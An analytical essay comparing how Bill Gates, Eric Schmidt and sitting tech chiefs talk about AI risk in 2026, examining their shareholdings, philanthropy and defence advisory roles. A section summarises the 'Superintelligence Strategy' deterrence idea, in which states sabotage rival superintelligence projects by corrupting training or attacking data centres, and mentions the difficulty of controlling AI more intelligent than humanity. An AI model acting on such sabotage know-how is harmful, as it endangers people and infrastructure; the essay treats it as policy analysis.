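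Mustafa Suleyman, Nadella's head of AI, was blunter. Huamani quotes him as saying that controlling something more intelligent than all of humanity is "already an immense challenge". Suleyman thinks Anthropic makes it harder by treating its model, Claude, too much like a person.

The two retired chiefs had less to do with these events. In August, Gates had given qualified support to a slowdown. On 21 September he responded to President Trump, who had called claims that AI could do serious harm a "hoax". Gates said Trump was "in the place that everybody else is in" and was asking whether AI wasn't just like past technologies (CBS News' *Bill Gates says Trump's AI views point to societal blind spot*). Schmidt's remarks in October were about China. It would be hard to guess just from what people said about slowing down that autumn that Schmidt was retired and Amodei was a sitting CEO.

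### The chiefs who said no

Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, dissented two days before the essay appeared, according to Parekh's *'All Together Now' in AI* (2026). He said each company should pace itself until it was confident in what it was releasing, that market forces were enough to make it do so, and that "we don't need any new laws". Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) reports that when he and Amodei spoke at a conference in San Francisco on 15 September, Amodei repeated his call for a slowdown and Huang's advice was to "run as fast as you can".

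Ten days later Nikesh Arora, chief executive of the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks, told CNBC that a slowdown was unrealistic and that the risk of extinction was "extremely small". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not everybody is going to pace themselves’*, reports that Arora also doubted the United States and China would coordinate. Arora, once Google's chief business officer, is another person who has left a senior job there without becoming alarmed.

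These refusals are a problem for Gates's claim that almost everyone in the industry is privately worried. A frightened chief executive would be safer avoiding the subject, but Huang, Zuckerberg and Arora chose to disagree with a proposal that other chiefs were praising. The simplest explanation is that they meant it. Huang's opinion does suit his interests, since Nvidia took in $96.2 billion in a single quarter by selling chips that a slower industry would be less eager to buy. But such an interest can shape what someone believes as well as what he says.

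### Do the laboratories gain from warning?

The usual objection to the September warnings is that they benefited the companies that made them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when he asked everyone to slow down, and was telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. An agreement that slows everyone equally benefits the leader by preserving its lead. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Karpf concludes that the industry shouldn't be left to police itself.

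David Sacks, a former Trump official, went further on the night of 12 September, when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily and said that if they didn't, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture". He meant that large companies can use safety rules to keep out smaller competitors. Critics had made the same charge against the July statement. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) found merit in that charge and noted another complaint, that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself.

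The laboratories also had reason to take the threat of a crackdown seriously. The midterm elections were 51 days away, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. Parekh recalls that in June the US government had taken Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms.

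Some of this is persuasive, but the argument from Anthropic's lead doesn't explain who agreed with Amodei. If pacing locks in the leader's advantage, Musk and Altman should have opposed it. Companies that are behind could also gain when the leader has to wait for its evaluators, but then every company, ahead or behind, has a selfish reason to agree, and Zuckerberg, whose company was also behind, refused. Because the theory can explain either answer from a company that is behind, it doesn't help explain why these chiefs answered differently.

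The charge of regulatory capture is harder to dismiss, but Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators in without waiting for a law, and those evaluators will be able to report incidents that the companies might prefer not to disclose. This partly meets Sacks's challenge, though letting inspectors in is a much smaller sacrifice than delaying a model.

Even if sitting chiefs warn about AI only because it helps their companies, their warnings are still evidence against the idea that office keeps chiefs quiet. If warnings can help a company, office will sometimes make its chief more outspoken. To guess which way a chief will lean, a listener would need to know what the company sells and where it stands with regulators.

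### The version that survives

The facts don't support the claim that chiefs hide their alarm until they retire. Gates voiced concern about AI in 2015, while he was a Microsoft director, and was fairly relaxed about it in July 2023, after he had left the board. Zuckerberg can say what he likes and isn't alarmed. Amodei and Altman have warned of extinction while running AI companies.

The facts better fit a narrower claim, that office seems to make a chief reluctant to say his own company should slow down while its rivals carry on. Amodei promised evaluators on his own authority, but he proposed slowing down together with others. Altman had raised the possibility in July, after more than a thousand people in the industry had asked for the means to do it, and he committed himself more firmly two and a half hours after his main competitor had. When several chiefs speak at once, none of them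 has to explain to investors why his company alone is holding back. This matters a lot because of the sums involved. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) estimates that roughly 40% of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI.

The speed of the replies on 12 September also gives Gates some support. Chiefs who had feuded for years agreed within nine hours that they should all go slower, which suggests that some of them already thought so and were waiting for someone else to go first. Gates had described people in the industry that way in August. But the chiefs had been saying since 2023 that AI was dangerous, so they had been holding back a willingness to act more than a belief in the danger.

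The evidence is thinner for Nadella and Pichai. In 2023 and again in July 2026, senior people at Google signed warnings whose best-known signers did not include Pichai, and in September Hassabis spoke first. Nadella left the 2023 statement to Horvitz and Scott but answered Amodei himself. Running a large, diversified company may make a chief slower to speak about catastrophe than the people who report to him, but it evidently doesn't stop him once the subject is widely covered in the news and his competitors have spoken.

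Retirement still makes one clear difference. Gates can say he would support slowing AI down without having to decide which Microsoft models to delay. If Altman said the same, he could expect his staff, his investors and David Sacks to ask which OpenAI models he would delay.

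## What do Gates and Schmidt still own, and which way does it pull?

Gates no longer has to choose which Microsoft models to delay, but he still owns shares in the company. Schmidt owns Alphabet shares and has also invested in rockets, drones, data centres and at least one frontier AI laboratory. Many of these investments are private, and some of the figures the press repeats are years old.

### Gates's Microsoft shares

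In October 2019, Gates owned 102,992,934 Microsoft shares, or 1.34% of the company, according to Microsoft's *2019 Proxy Statement* (2019). This is the last firm number for his stake. Microsoft had to publish it because he was a director, and he left the board five months later. An American shareholder who isn't a director or executive and owns less than 5% of a company usually doesn't have to report the holding.

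In May 2026 Barron's reported, citing FactSet, that Gates still owned 103 million Microsoft shares worth $43 billion (as cited in Maliarenko, 2026, *Bill Gates' foundation sold its entire stake in Microsoft*). Zonebourse's *Bill Gates* page lists 102,992,934 shares, exactly the number in the 2019 proxy statement. It puts the stake at 1.39% instead of 1.34% only because Microsoft now has fewer shares, about 7.43 billion according to its *Form 10-K* (2026). The data services are probably still copying the 2019 number, though it is possible that Gates has not bought, sold or given away a single Microsoft share since then.

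Gates has given away a great deal since 2019. In July 2022 he promised his foundation $20 billion. That quarter, the Gates Foundation Trust, which invests the foundation's money, gained 38.3 million Microsoft shares, then worth about $10 billion. GuruFocus calls this a purchase, but a gift from Gates seems more likely. If the shares came from his own holding, he would have about 65 million left, or 0.9% of the company.

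That fits the estimate of about 1% in Nairametrics (2026), which relies on Bloomberg's ranking of billionaires. The same article lists the waste company Republic Services as Gates's largest identified holding. He may own anywhere from 65 million to 103 million Microsoft shares, but the lower figure is easier to believe because a Microsoft stake of around $40 billion would probably have ranked first.

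### The rest of Gates's money

The trust's Microsoft shares are easier to follow, because large investment managers have to disclose their American shares every quarter. HoldingsIntel's *Gates Foundation Trust's holdings in Microsoft Corporation* shows 28.5 million shares in March 2025, 26.2 million in June, 9.2 million in September and 7.7 million in December. The trust had sold the rest by the end of March 2026, according to a 15 May filing summarised in Blarkad's *Gates Foundation Trust* (2026). Gates can't spend the charity's money on himself, but he is the trust's sole trustee, and Maliarenko says he influences its investments.

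The trust sold the last of its Microsoft shares about five months before Gates published his warning, which might look suspicious. It also sold at a good time, as the share price fell from about $513 at the end of September 2025 to $370 six months later.

But the selling began in the last quarter of 2023, according to GeekWire (2026), only a few months after Gates called the risks of AI manageable. GeekWire adds that the final sale didn't reflect a loss of confidence in Microsoft. The foundation plans to close in 2045 and give away $9 billion this year, so its trust has to sell assets. Microsoft was an obvious choice because it made up 27% of the trust's holdings at its peak in 2022.

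Nairametrics reports that Bloomberg put Gates's personal wealth at $102 billion on 7 April 2026. Most of it is in Cascade Investment, his private holding company, which has stakes in Canadian National Railway, the tractor maker Deere, and Ecolab, which sells cleaning and water treatment products. The total is a rough estimate. In July 2025 Bloomberg lowered its estimate by about $50 billion by assuming that his assets had grown more slowly, partly to allow for his charitable giving.

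Gates also has investments that benefit when AI companies need more electricity. He founded the nuclear company TerraPower well before the AI boom, and by February 2026 Meta and other large data-centre companies were starting to make deals with it, according to a headline on Fortune's *Bill Gates* page. TerraPower is private, so it doesn't have to disclose the size of his stake.

The trust has $4.5 billion in Caterpillar, which sells generators to data centres and has many other customers. That stake rose in value by about $860 million in the first three months of 2026, without the trust buying more shares. The foundation's money is therefore still partly tied to the AI boom, even after the sale of its Microsoft shares.

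### Schmidt's shares and companies

Schmidt owned 48.8 million Alphabet shares on 30 June 2025, down from 56.9 million six months earlier, according to SecForm4's *Real time Form 13D and 13G transaction reports*. The site lists this as 0.83%, which is his share of Alphabet's Class A stock. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2025) lists about 12.1 billion shares across all three classes, so he owned roughly 0.4% of the company.

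Schmidt may own a good deal more than his filing shows, because that type of report covers only voting stock. In 2014 Google gave every shareholder one new non-voting Class C share for each share they already had. If he kept as many Class C shares as Class A, his stake would be twice as large as the filing shows.

He may also have sold shares since then. PortfolioSavvy listed no report from him after August 2025, but someone who owns such a small percentage usually doesn't have to file one.

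Schmidt invested in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021. The company's announcement named him but not the amount he put in. Even a small stake could now be worth a lot if he has kept it. Amazon, which first invested more than two years later, says its $8 billion investment is worth more than $70 billion, according to Fortune (2026). Schmidt also owns a little of Anthropic through Alphabet, whose stake Fortune put at an estimated 14% before Alphabet committed another $40 billion.

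He has another interest in AI through Relativity Space, the rocket company he runs. He bought a controlling stake when he became its chief executive in March 2025, and two months later he appeared to confirm on X that he wanted to use it to put data centres in orbit. He also co-founded and chairs Bolt Data & Energy, which announced plans in December 2025 for data-centre campuses in West Texas, and he started White Stork, which makes military drones that use AI. All three companies are private, so outsiders can't easily value his stakes.

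Bloomberg estimated Schmidt's wealth at about $64.3 billion in 2026, according to Wikipedia's *Eric Schmidt*. His Class A shares would make up less than a third of that at mid-2026 prices. He owns parts of companies that sell AI models and of others that would house the computers.

### What Nadella and Pichai own and earn

Nadella had 951,502 Microsoft shares in October 2019, less than a hundredth of what Gates had. Microsoft had promised Nadella about 1.5 million more if he stayed and met his targets. He has received and sold many shares since, so the 2019 number is only a rough guide to what he owns today.

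Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft says Stripe's Collison brings 'deep expertise in technology'* that Satya Nadella's pay for the year to June 2026 was $90.6 million, and attributes the drop from the previous year to weaker Xbox revenue. The previous year's $96.5 million included about $84 million in stock awards, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella's Pay Jumps to $96.5 Mn*. The value of most of his pay therefore rises or falls with Microsoft's share price before he can sell it.

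Pichai owned 0.02% of Alphabet in July 2025 and was worth $1.1 billion, much of it in cash, according to Fortune (2025). He regularly sells shares under plans he sets up in advance. These plans protect him from accusations of insider trading and give him less reason to worry about the share price on any particular day.

Alphabet pays Pichai mainly through large stock awards every three years. In March 2026 it gave him a package worth up to $692 million over three years if he meets every target. Part of it is in Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, and Wing, its drone-delivery company. Even a fraction of the maximum would be large relative to his wealth.

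### If both shares fell by 10 percent

Microsoft and Alphabet shares were each worth about $373 in mid-2026. Zonebourse's valuation of Gates's stake implies that price for Microsoft at the end of June, and Business Today's *Larry Page enters $300 billion club amid Alphabet stock surge* (2026) gives it for Alphabet on 15 July. At that price, a 10% fall would take about $37 off every share that any of the four men owns, though technology shares have since fallen sharply.

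Gates would lose $3.8 billion if he holds 103 million shares, or $2.4 billion if he holds 65 million. Pichai's 0.02% stake is about 2.4 million shares, so he would lose about $90 million. The other two figures are calculated the same way.

| | Shares assumed | Loss from a 10% fall | Loss as a share of wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates | 65–103 million in Microsoft | $2.4–3.8 billion | 2.4–3.8% |
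| Schmidt | 49 million in Alphabet; 98 million if he kept matching Class C shares | $1.8 billion; $3.6 billion | 2.8%; 5.7% |
| Pichai | 2.4 million in Alphabet | $90 million | 4–6% |
| Nadella | 0.95 million in Microsoft, as in 2019 | $35 million | Less than 10% |

Pichai's percentage is a range because Fortune's estimate of his wealth is a year older than the share price. In July 2025 his Alphabet shares made up about 42% of his wealth, so a 10% fall in their price would have cost him about 4% of it. The price then nearly doubled. If he has sold none of the shares, they now make up closer to 60%, and the same fall would cost him about 6%. Nadella's percentage is an upper limit because it assumes he owns nothing except Microsoft shares.

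Gates probably loses the most in dollars, and Nadella the least. As a share of wealth, Pichai loses more than Gates, and more than Schmidt unless Schmidt kept most of his Class C shares. Nadella could rank anywhere on this measure. The rankings differ because the percentage loss depends on how much else each man owns, as well as how many shares he has. Gates also has stakes in a railway, a tractor maker and a waste company. Pichai has far fewer shares, but they make up a much larger part of his wealth.

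The percentage is probably a better guide than the dollar figure to how much a man worries about his own comfort. But none of these four would have to change how he lives, and Gates has promised to give away nearly all his money over two decades. A loss of $2.4 billion to $3.8 billion would fall mainly on the people his foundation helps, since it equals between a quarter and nearly half of this year's planned grants. If Gates thinks about Microsoft's share price at all, he may well think about how many vaccines the money could buy, and the dollar figure matters more for that.

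The example also leaves out pay, which matters a lot for Nadella. His $35 million loss is less than five months' pay at the latest rate, so he has more to lose from an angry board than from a bad week on the stock market.

### Does the message follow the money?

The policies Gates favours are almost the opposite of what he would propose if he were trying to raise the value of his investments in Microsoft, Deere and TerraPower. His main proposal, a tax on AI use, would make Microsoft's AI products more expensive and slow their spread. He also wants to tax robots, and Deere sells self-driving tractors. A global slowdown in AI, which he says he would probably support, would weaken the demand for electricity that brings data-centre companies to TerraPower.

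Gates wouldn't lose much money by saying it, though. If a government adopted the tax and Microsoft's share price fell 5%, he would lose between $1.2 billion and $1.9 billion, less than 2% of his wealth. No large country seems close to adopting such a tax. His holdings make it hard to accuse him of greed, but his willingness to lose the money isn't strong evidence of conviction, because he already planned to give it away.

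Gates's plan to confine open models to platforms that governments can check suits his investments better. Microsoft's cloud business is such a platform, and it would gain customers who now run open models on their own machines. The rule would also help OpenAI and Anthropic, whose closed models compete with free ones, and Microsoft has invested in both. Schmidt's complaint that China's open models are outside American control similarly suits his interests in Alphabet and, if he still owns a stake, Anthropic.

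But the safety argument for the rule doesn't depend on who owns shares. The gain to Gates is also uncertain, since Microsoft makes money by renting out computers that run open models too. The overlap is a reason to examine more closely who would own the approved platforms, and to ask whether universities or public bodies could run some of them.

Schmidt has faced sharper criticism. Around the time of his December 2024 remark about unplugging AI, he told PBS that the future of war was "AI, networked drones of many different kinds". He said people should stay well behind the front while AI controlled the weapons ahead of them, though he wanted humans to keep "meaningful" control. Gizmodo's *Eric Schmidt Says AI Is Becoming Dangerously Powerful* pointed out that White Stork was supplying such drones to Ukraine. It criticized leaders like Schmidt for warning about AI while selling the solution,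 and accused Altman of doing the same with ChatGPT subscriptions.

This is a fair criticism of what Schmidt said about drones. If a defence ministry believes that the next war will depend on networked drones, it will buy some, and his company makes them. The criticism is much less fair to the idea of unplugging AI, which would do nothing for drone sales and could badly hurt Alphabet and Anthropic. Gizmodo answers that Schmidt hopes the companies he has invested in will be the ones "holding the plug". That could be true, but it is a guess about his motives, and a critic could make the same guess about anyone who owns technology shares and wants AI to be safe.

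The article carries no reply from Schmidt. In a talk at Stanford earlier that year, he had said he took up the drone work because watching Russian tanks destroy apartment buildings in Ukraine had driven him crazy. He had started the company with Sebastian Thrun, his co-author on the 2016 Fortune article. His explanation is believable. He may have invested in drones because he already believed they would decide wars, whereas his critics assume that the investment came before the belief. Most investors put money into things they expect to matter, so an investor's opinions would match his portfolio whether he was honest or not.

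His views on electricity raise the same difficulty. Bolt announced plans to build data centres eight months after he told Congress how much more electricity they would need. He may have seen a shortage and tried to fix it, or he may have been preparing the market for his own company. Others can check whether the shortage exists, because utilities publish how much power their customers ask for, but a forecast about the next war is much harder to check.

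Gates has been more open about the reasons to doubt him. He conceded to The New York Times that his vast wealth and his history as Microsoft's aggressive chief executive might make him a flawed messenger, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. In 2000, a court found that Microsoft had repeatedly abused its monopoly while he was in charge. He is right that he is free of the profit incentives of running a company, but he leaves out the incentives of owning shares in one. He probably holds at least $24 billion in Microsoft stock.

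Gates's and Schmidt's proposed remedies are a better test of their financial interests' influence than their warnings are. Almost any statement that AI is powerful, even dangerously powerful, can help someone who owns AI shares, but with a remedy it is clearer who would pay. AI companies and their customers would pay Gates's tax, and he owns part of one of the largest of those companies. Schmidt's preferred remedies are more power stations, more data centres and a stronger American position in AI, all of which would bring business to companies he owns. He could still be right about all of them, but his financial interest is a reason to want support from someone who doesn't share it.

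### What leaving the job changes

A chief executive who leaves a company isn't always free to criticise it. Under the rules in Microsoft's 2019 proxy statement, the company would have owed Nadella $96.8 million if it had dismissed him without cause that June. About two-thirds of that came from a severance plan, and to collect that part he would have had to sign an agreement not to disparage Microsoft and not to work for a competitor for a year.

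Under the same rules, employees who retired after 55 with at least 15 years' service kept collecting most of the stock awards they had received more than a year before they left. Nadella is 59 and joined Microsoft in 1992, so if those terms still apply, he could retire now and receive new Microsoft shares for up to three more years. Similarly, Google gave Schmidt a stock award worth $100 million, paid out over four years, when he handed the chief executive's job to Larry Page in 2011.

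Gates and Schmidt no longer depend on their old companies for pay, and the boards can't dismiss them over an interview. Nadella and Pichai, who now run those companies, still depend on them for pay and can be dismissed. But Gates probably owns at least 65 times as many Microsoft shares as Nadella, and on the latest available figures Schmidt owns about 20 times as many Alphabet shares as Pichai.

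## How do philanthropy and national-security work shape the risks they name?

After they stopped running their companies, Gates turned to fighting disease and poverty, and Schmidt spent much of his time advising the US government on defence. Gates was warning about epidemics and Schmidt about China long before either gave his starkest warnings about AI. Each now describes AI partly as a worse version of the danger he already knew. Their experience makes them better informed about those dangers, but it may also make them too quick to see them in AI.

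### From Ebola to AI

In March 2015, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, Gates gave a TED talk on how badly prepared the world was for a pandemic. He said that if anything killed more than 10 million people in the next few decades, it would most likely be a virus rather than a war, as Futurism recalls. That May Gates, then 59, put the chance of an epidemic far worse than Ebola in his lifetime at "well over 50%", according to Fortune (2015). His example was the Spanish flu of 1918–19, which killed between 30 and 50 million people. Covid appeared less than five years after the talk.

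By 2017 Gates was also worried about bioterrorism. He said its probability was "very hard to rate" but the potential damage was huge, according to Business Insider's *Bill Gates warns that a new kind of terrorism could be coming*. In February he told leaders at the Munich Security Conference that the next epidemic had a good chance of starting "on a computer screen", Shen (2017) reported. He was referring to the use of genetic engineering to design a virus, which no chatbot could have helped with at the time.

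In a January 2026 letter, Gates recalled his TED talk and wrote that "an even greater risk than a naturally caused pandemic" was that a non-government group would use open-source AI tools to design a weapon, according to Fortune (2026). In September he said such a weapon could be "worse than smallpox", and that AI "makes nuclear weapons look like nothing", Osmonbekov reports. At a Financial Times conference in London, he accused the Trump administration of holding back international efforts to prepare, according to the Israeli news site ynet.

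In December, Gates asked the incoming Congress to take seven steps on AI, starting in January (*My open letter to Congress about AI*). According to Faisal (2026), in *Bill Gates Warns Congress AI Could Enable a 'Large-Scale Bioterrorism Attack'*, the letter warns of a "large-scale bioterrorism attack" and is about people misusing AI rather than machines turning against humanity.

Gates's long-standing concern about pandemics probably doesn't fully explain his later warning about AI and engineered disease. He had already been warning about engineered disease for six years when he published his July 2023 essay on the risks of AI, yet it wasn't among the essay's main headings. Those were misinformation, cyberattacks, lost jobs, bias and students who never learn to write. AI's progress since then seems to have prompted the later warning, and his years of work on epidemics may explain why he ranked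 the risk so high.

### Fifty times the risk of a natural pandemic

In an interview on the day he published his August 2026 essay, Gates said the risk of bioterrorism was about 50 times higher than the risk of a natural pandemic, according to Tech Brew. Tech Brew doesn't identify the interview or give any basis for the figure. Nine years earlier, Gates had said the probability was very hard to rate.

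The number is hard to interpret as a probability. In January 2025 Gates put the chance of a natural pandemic in the next four years at between 10% and 15%, according to Fortune (2025). Fifty times 10% is 500%, and a probability can't exceed 100%. If he meant how often such events happen, the same numbers would imply one or two engineered pandemics every year, and he hasn't predicted anything like that.

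He may have been combining the chance of an attack with the number of people it would kill. The billion deaths he mentioned on *Meet the Press* would be 50 times 20 million, a figure within the range of estimates for Covid's full toll. By that measure, an engineered pandemic as likely as a natural one would carry 50 times the risk. But this is a guess, and he may have picked a large number for emphasis.

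Specialists have given much lower figures. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity specialists how likely people were to cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000. The median answer was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a team of top virologists at solving laboratory problems. Gates's estimate for a natural pandemic works out to roughly 3% or 4% a year. The estimates aren't strictly comparable, because Gates didn't say how many deaths he would count as a pandemic, and AI has improved a great deal since the survey. Still, the specialists would have to be wrong by a factor of about 100 for Gates to be right about probability alone.

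But bioterrorism could deserve Gates's attention even if his number is far too high. A 1% chance each year of an attack that kills 500 million people would average 5 million deaths a year. Gates's 2023 essay on AI, reposted by SHRM as *The Age of AI has Begun*, gives the same figure for annual deaths of children under five. Someone who has spent decades asking where money can prevent the most deaths will take that risk very seriously, while a chief executive planning next year's products may reasonably ignore it.

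But the calculation depends heavily on that 1%, which nobody has a good way to measure. AI also removes only some of the practical obstacles to making a biological weapon, as ynet points out.

### A thousand clinics

Gates was first drawn to AI and biology by hope. In 2022 he challenged OpenAI to build a model that could pass an advanced high-school biology exam. He chose biology because the exam tests reasoning as well as memory. Within months, the model did very well. In his 2023 essay, he asked what AI could do about the world's worst inequities, above all in health. He noted that deaths of young children had halved in two decades, from 10 million a year.

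In 2023 the Gates Foundation gave nearly 50 grants of up to $100,000 each to AI projects in low- and middle-income countries. In 2025 it joined Steve Ballmer's philanthropic group and other funders in a plan to spend $1 billion over 15 years on tools, many of them using AI, for people such as American social workers and public defenders. Anthropic agreed to help with the technology.

In January 2026 the foundation announced a partnership with OpenAI and the government of Rwanda to improve care in health clinics (Gates, in *A big announcement on AI in Africa*). The foundation and OpenAI committed $50 million in funding, technology and support to the programme, Horizon1000. They aim to reach 1,000 clinics in African countries by 2028, starting in Rwanda.

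This work gives Gates reasons to want AI to spread quickly. If a chatbot can help an overworked nurse in Rwanda recognise a dangerous fever, each year of delay means more deaths. The work also gives him reasons to warn about AI, because an engineered disease would probably do the most harm where doctors are scarcest. Axios quotes him as writing in August that AI would be either "the greatest equalizer ever invented, or the worst source of injustice". Wanting AI to spread quickly doesn't necessarily contradict wanting stricter safeguards.

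Gates's proposals could conflict, however. A clinic with a poor internet connection might want a free model that runs on its own laptop, and his plan to confine open models to approved platforms would make that harder. A small model that can answer questions about malaria but can't design molecules might fall outside the rule. But he has complained that safety filters keep people with cancer from getting the best answers, so the boundary between medical help and dangerous knowledge will matter a lot to the people his foundation serves.

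The partnerships also give him a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. He needs OpenAI's help in Rwanda, and in August he avoided criticising any company by name. But he called self-regulation of "the most dangerous tool ever invented" unacceptable, so if he is holding back to protect the partnerships, he is doing so mostly by not naming companies.

Philanthropy also gives Gates access to heads of government that few researchers who worry about AI and disease have. He already meets these leaders to discuss vaccines, and he has promised to raise AI every time he talks to one. "I only have two issues," he told The New York Times, meaning AI and global health.

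### Schmidt at the Pentagon

Schmidt began advising the Pentagon in 2016, while he was still Alphabet's executive chairman. Defense Secretary Ash Carter chose him to lead the new Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside experts. That summer Schmidt told the general in charge of US special forces that the military was terrible at machine learning, and that he could solve most of its problems if he spent a day "under your tent", The New York Times later reported.

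Eric Schmidt, Google's former CEO, chaired the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Board until 2020. In 2019 the board proposed ethical principles for military AI, including that people should be able to switch off a system that behaves in ways they didn't intend. The Pentagon adopted a version of the principles the following year.

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and Schmidt chaired it. Its 15 members included Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andy Jassy, who then ran Amazon's cloud business. In its final report in March 2021, the commission told Congress that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". It wanted the government to raise spending on non-military AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026, and to keep the United States at least two generations ahead of China in making advanced chips. It opposed a global ban on autonomous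 weapons, because nobody could be sure that Russia and China would obey one.

The commission also proposed a new academy to train technical staff for the government. Gates made a similar point in September, when he said that governments lack the expertise in AI that they once had in nuclear weapons, because private companies developed AI.

When the commission closed in 2021, Schmidt paid to continue its work through the Special Competitive Studies Project, and the commission's executive director moved there to run it. Its model was a project Henry Kissinger directed for the Rockefeller family's fund in the 1950s to plan American Cold War strategy. Schmidt also wrote two books about AI with Kissinger, who first became known for a book on nuclear weapons.

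Schmidt has also funded research on AI safety. In 2022 he and his wife, Wendy, promised $125 million over five years to AI2050, which supports researchers working on hard problems in AI, including how to make it safe. In 2025 their organisation Schmidt Sciences announced another $10 million specifically for the science of AI safety. These are useful sums in a field with few large donors, though they total about 0.2% of his estimated wealth.

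Schmidt's public work has led him to see several different dangers as a contest between countries. He sat on a congressional commission on biotechnology, which reported in April 2025. Gates worries about bioterrorism, but the commission's main warning was that China was overtaking the United States in the biotechnology industry. Schmidt may be right about China, but he isn't an impartial judge of how much the competition matters. He chairs a think tank that was founded to help America compete and would have much less to do if the competition didn't matter.

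### Superintelligence Strategy

Schmidt's most developed account of the danger is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. Scale AI prepares training data and has sold AI services to the Pentagon.

Four months earlier, a commission that advises Congress on China had recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental work. Schmidt, Hendrycks and Wang think this would backfire. The Manhattan Project worked partly because it was secret, but a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. China would have to assume that the United States was trying to gain permanent power over it, and would have strong reason to stop the project. It might also start a crash programme of its own.

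"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that rivals will restrain each other through what it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Suppose the United States begins a project in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI, and Chinese spies find out. China's leaders fear that the Americans will either keep control of a superintelligence and be able to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and put everyone in danger. China therefore threatens sabotage. It could begin by secretly corrupting the training, then attack the computers or their power supply, and bomb the data centre as a last resort. American leaders can foresee this, so they don't start the project, and China doesn't start one for the same reasons.

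The arrangement would work only if each side understood what the other would do. The paper therefore recommends that governments make clear in advance which projects would provoke an attack and how a conflict might escalate, build large data centres away from cities, and find ways to inspect one another's work. It also recommends that they track advanced chips and protect the most capable models from theft so that terrorists can't get hold of them, which is close to what Gates wants.

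An obvious objection to *Superintelligence Strategy* is that it encourages countries to bomb one another's data centres. The paper answers that it describes a situation that may soon exist, much as Cold War writers described mutual assured destruction without calling for nuclear war. It argues that states already have the means and motive to sabotage a threatening project, and that careful planning could prevent escalation. This answer is reasonable but incomplete, because the paper also recommends ways to build a stable system around the threat. A former Pentagon adviser who discusses such attacks in public may make them easier for officials to consider.

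The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objected to deterrence in 2025 on the grounds that a country can see a missile launch but may not be able to see an AI model start to improve itself. A government that waits for proof may act too late, but if it acts on suspicion, it may attack an ordinary data centre and start a needless war. Defenders of deterrence reply that governments don't need certainty, because a serious project requires a huge amount of computing power and thousands of staff, and spies can watch both.

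Schmidt's later remarks about Chinese engineers getting around weaker hardware undercut that reply. If clever software can replace some of the chips, a rival learns less from counting chips about how far a project has got. Spies inside the laboratories might still know, but then deterrence depends on each country successfully spying on the other, and on leaders believing their spies during a crisis.

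The paper also helps explain why Schmidt asked Congress for vast numbers of data centres a month after describing how a rival might bomb one. He objects to a secret push for superintelligence that other countries can't tolerate, but he thinks America needs plenty of computing power for everything else. This distinction is hard to apply because the same data centre can be used for both.

### Investing while advising

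In October 2022, CNBC reported that Schmidt and organisations connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the commission on AI. One of the first, about five months after his appointment, was in Beacon, a start-up that uses AI to manage freight. Meanwhile, the commission was drafting proposals that became law and directed billions of dollars to the industry. The public had no list of his investments to compare with his advice.

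Walter Shaub, who once led the US government's ethics office, told CNBC that someone leading such a commission shouldn't also invest in AI. Senator Elizabeth Warren later asked the defense secretary how the Pentagon had handled Schmidt's conflicts of interest. Schmidt's spokesperson said he had followed all the rules, and CNBC found no sign that he had broken any.

That answer deals with whether he acted legally, which wasn't the critics' main concern. Congress had wanted industry figures on the commission because they understood the technology, and several other members worked for companies that could expect to gain from its advice. But everyone knew that Jassy worked for Amazon, while readers of the commission's report had no comparable way of knowing which start-ups Schmidt stood to profit from. He could have published the list with little trouble.

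His views probably didn't come from his investments. He had been telling the Pentagon to use more AI since 2016, and a chairman with no shares might have asked for the same $32 billion. The investments are more of a problem for the details of the advice, such as which technologies the government should buy first, because an investor in dozens of companies could gain from those details without anyone noticing.

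### What each job makes easy to miss

Nadella and Pichai spend much of their time with people who want something from their companies now. Customers want AI that works and costs less. Towns want cheaper electricity. Competition regulators want to know whether one company controls too much of a market, and in 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search. Given these demands, it is unsurprising that Nadella warns about a few models taking over whole industries, while Pichai talks about disruption that people can adapt to. Microsoft's customers don't complain about engineered pandemics, and a complaint made after one began would come too late to prevent it.

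Amodei's case suggests that training may matter more here than whether someone still runs a company. Amodei, a sitting CEO, studied biophysics before he worked on AI. In July 2023 he told a Senate committee that within two or three years AI could help many more people carry out biological attacks. Gates, who is retired and had spent years preparing for pandemics, left engineered disease out of the main headings of his essay that month and connected AI to this risk much later.

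Gates's philanthropy has accustomed him to filling gaps that markets and governments leave, so he tends to propose new institutions and has much less to say about making a company pay for the harm its model does. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2026), in *Gates joke here, maybe "Bryson at the Gates of Dawning AI"*, agrees with him about cybercrime, autonomous weapons and children. But she would start with the companies, and charge them "a fortune" if they don't make sure their products are governable, maintainable and safe to use.

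Bryson also objects that Gates treats generative AI, which produces text and pictures, as if it were the only real AI. She suspects this helps keep the older kinds, which actually make money, away from regulators. Her point about motive is speculative, and she wrote the response in a hurry. But Gates's warnings focus on what the newest models can do, and he says little about older systems, such as those that choose which advertisements people see.

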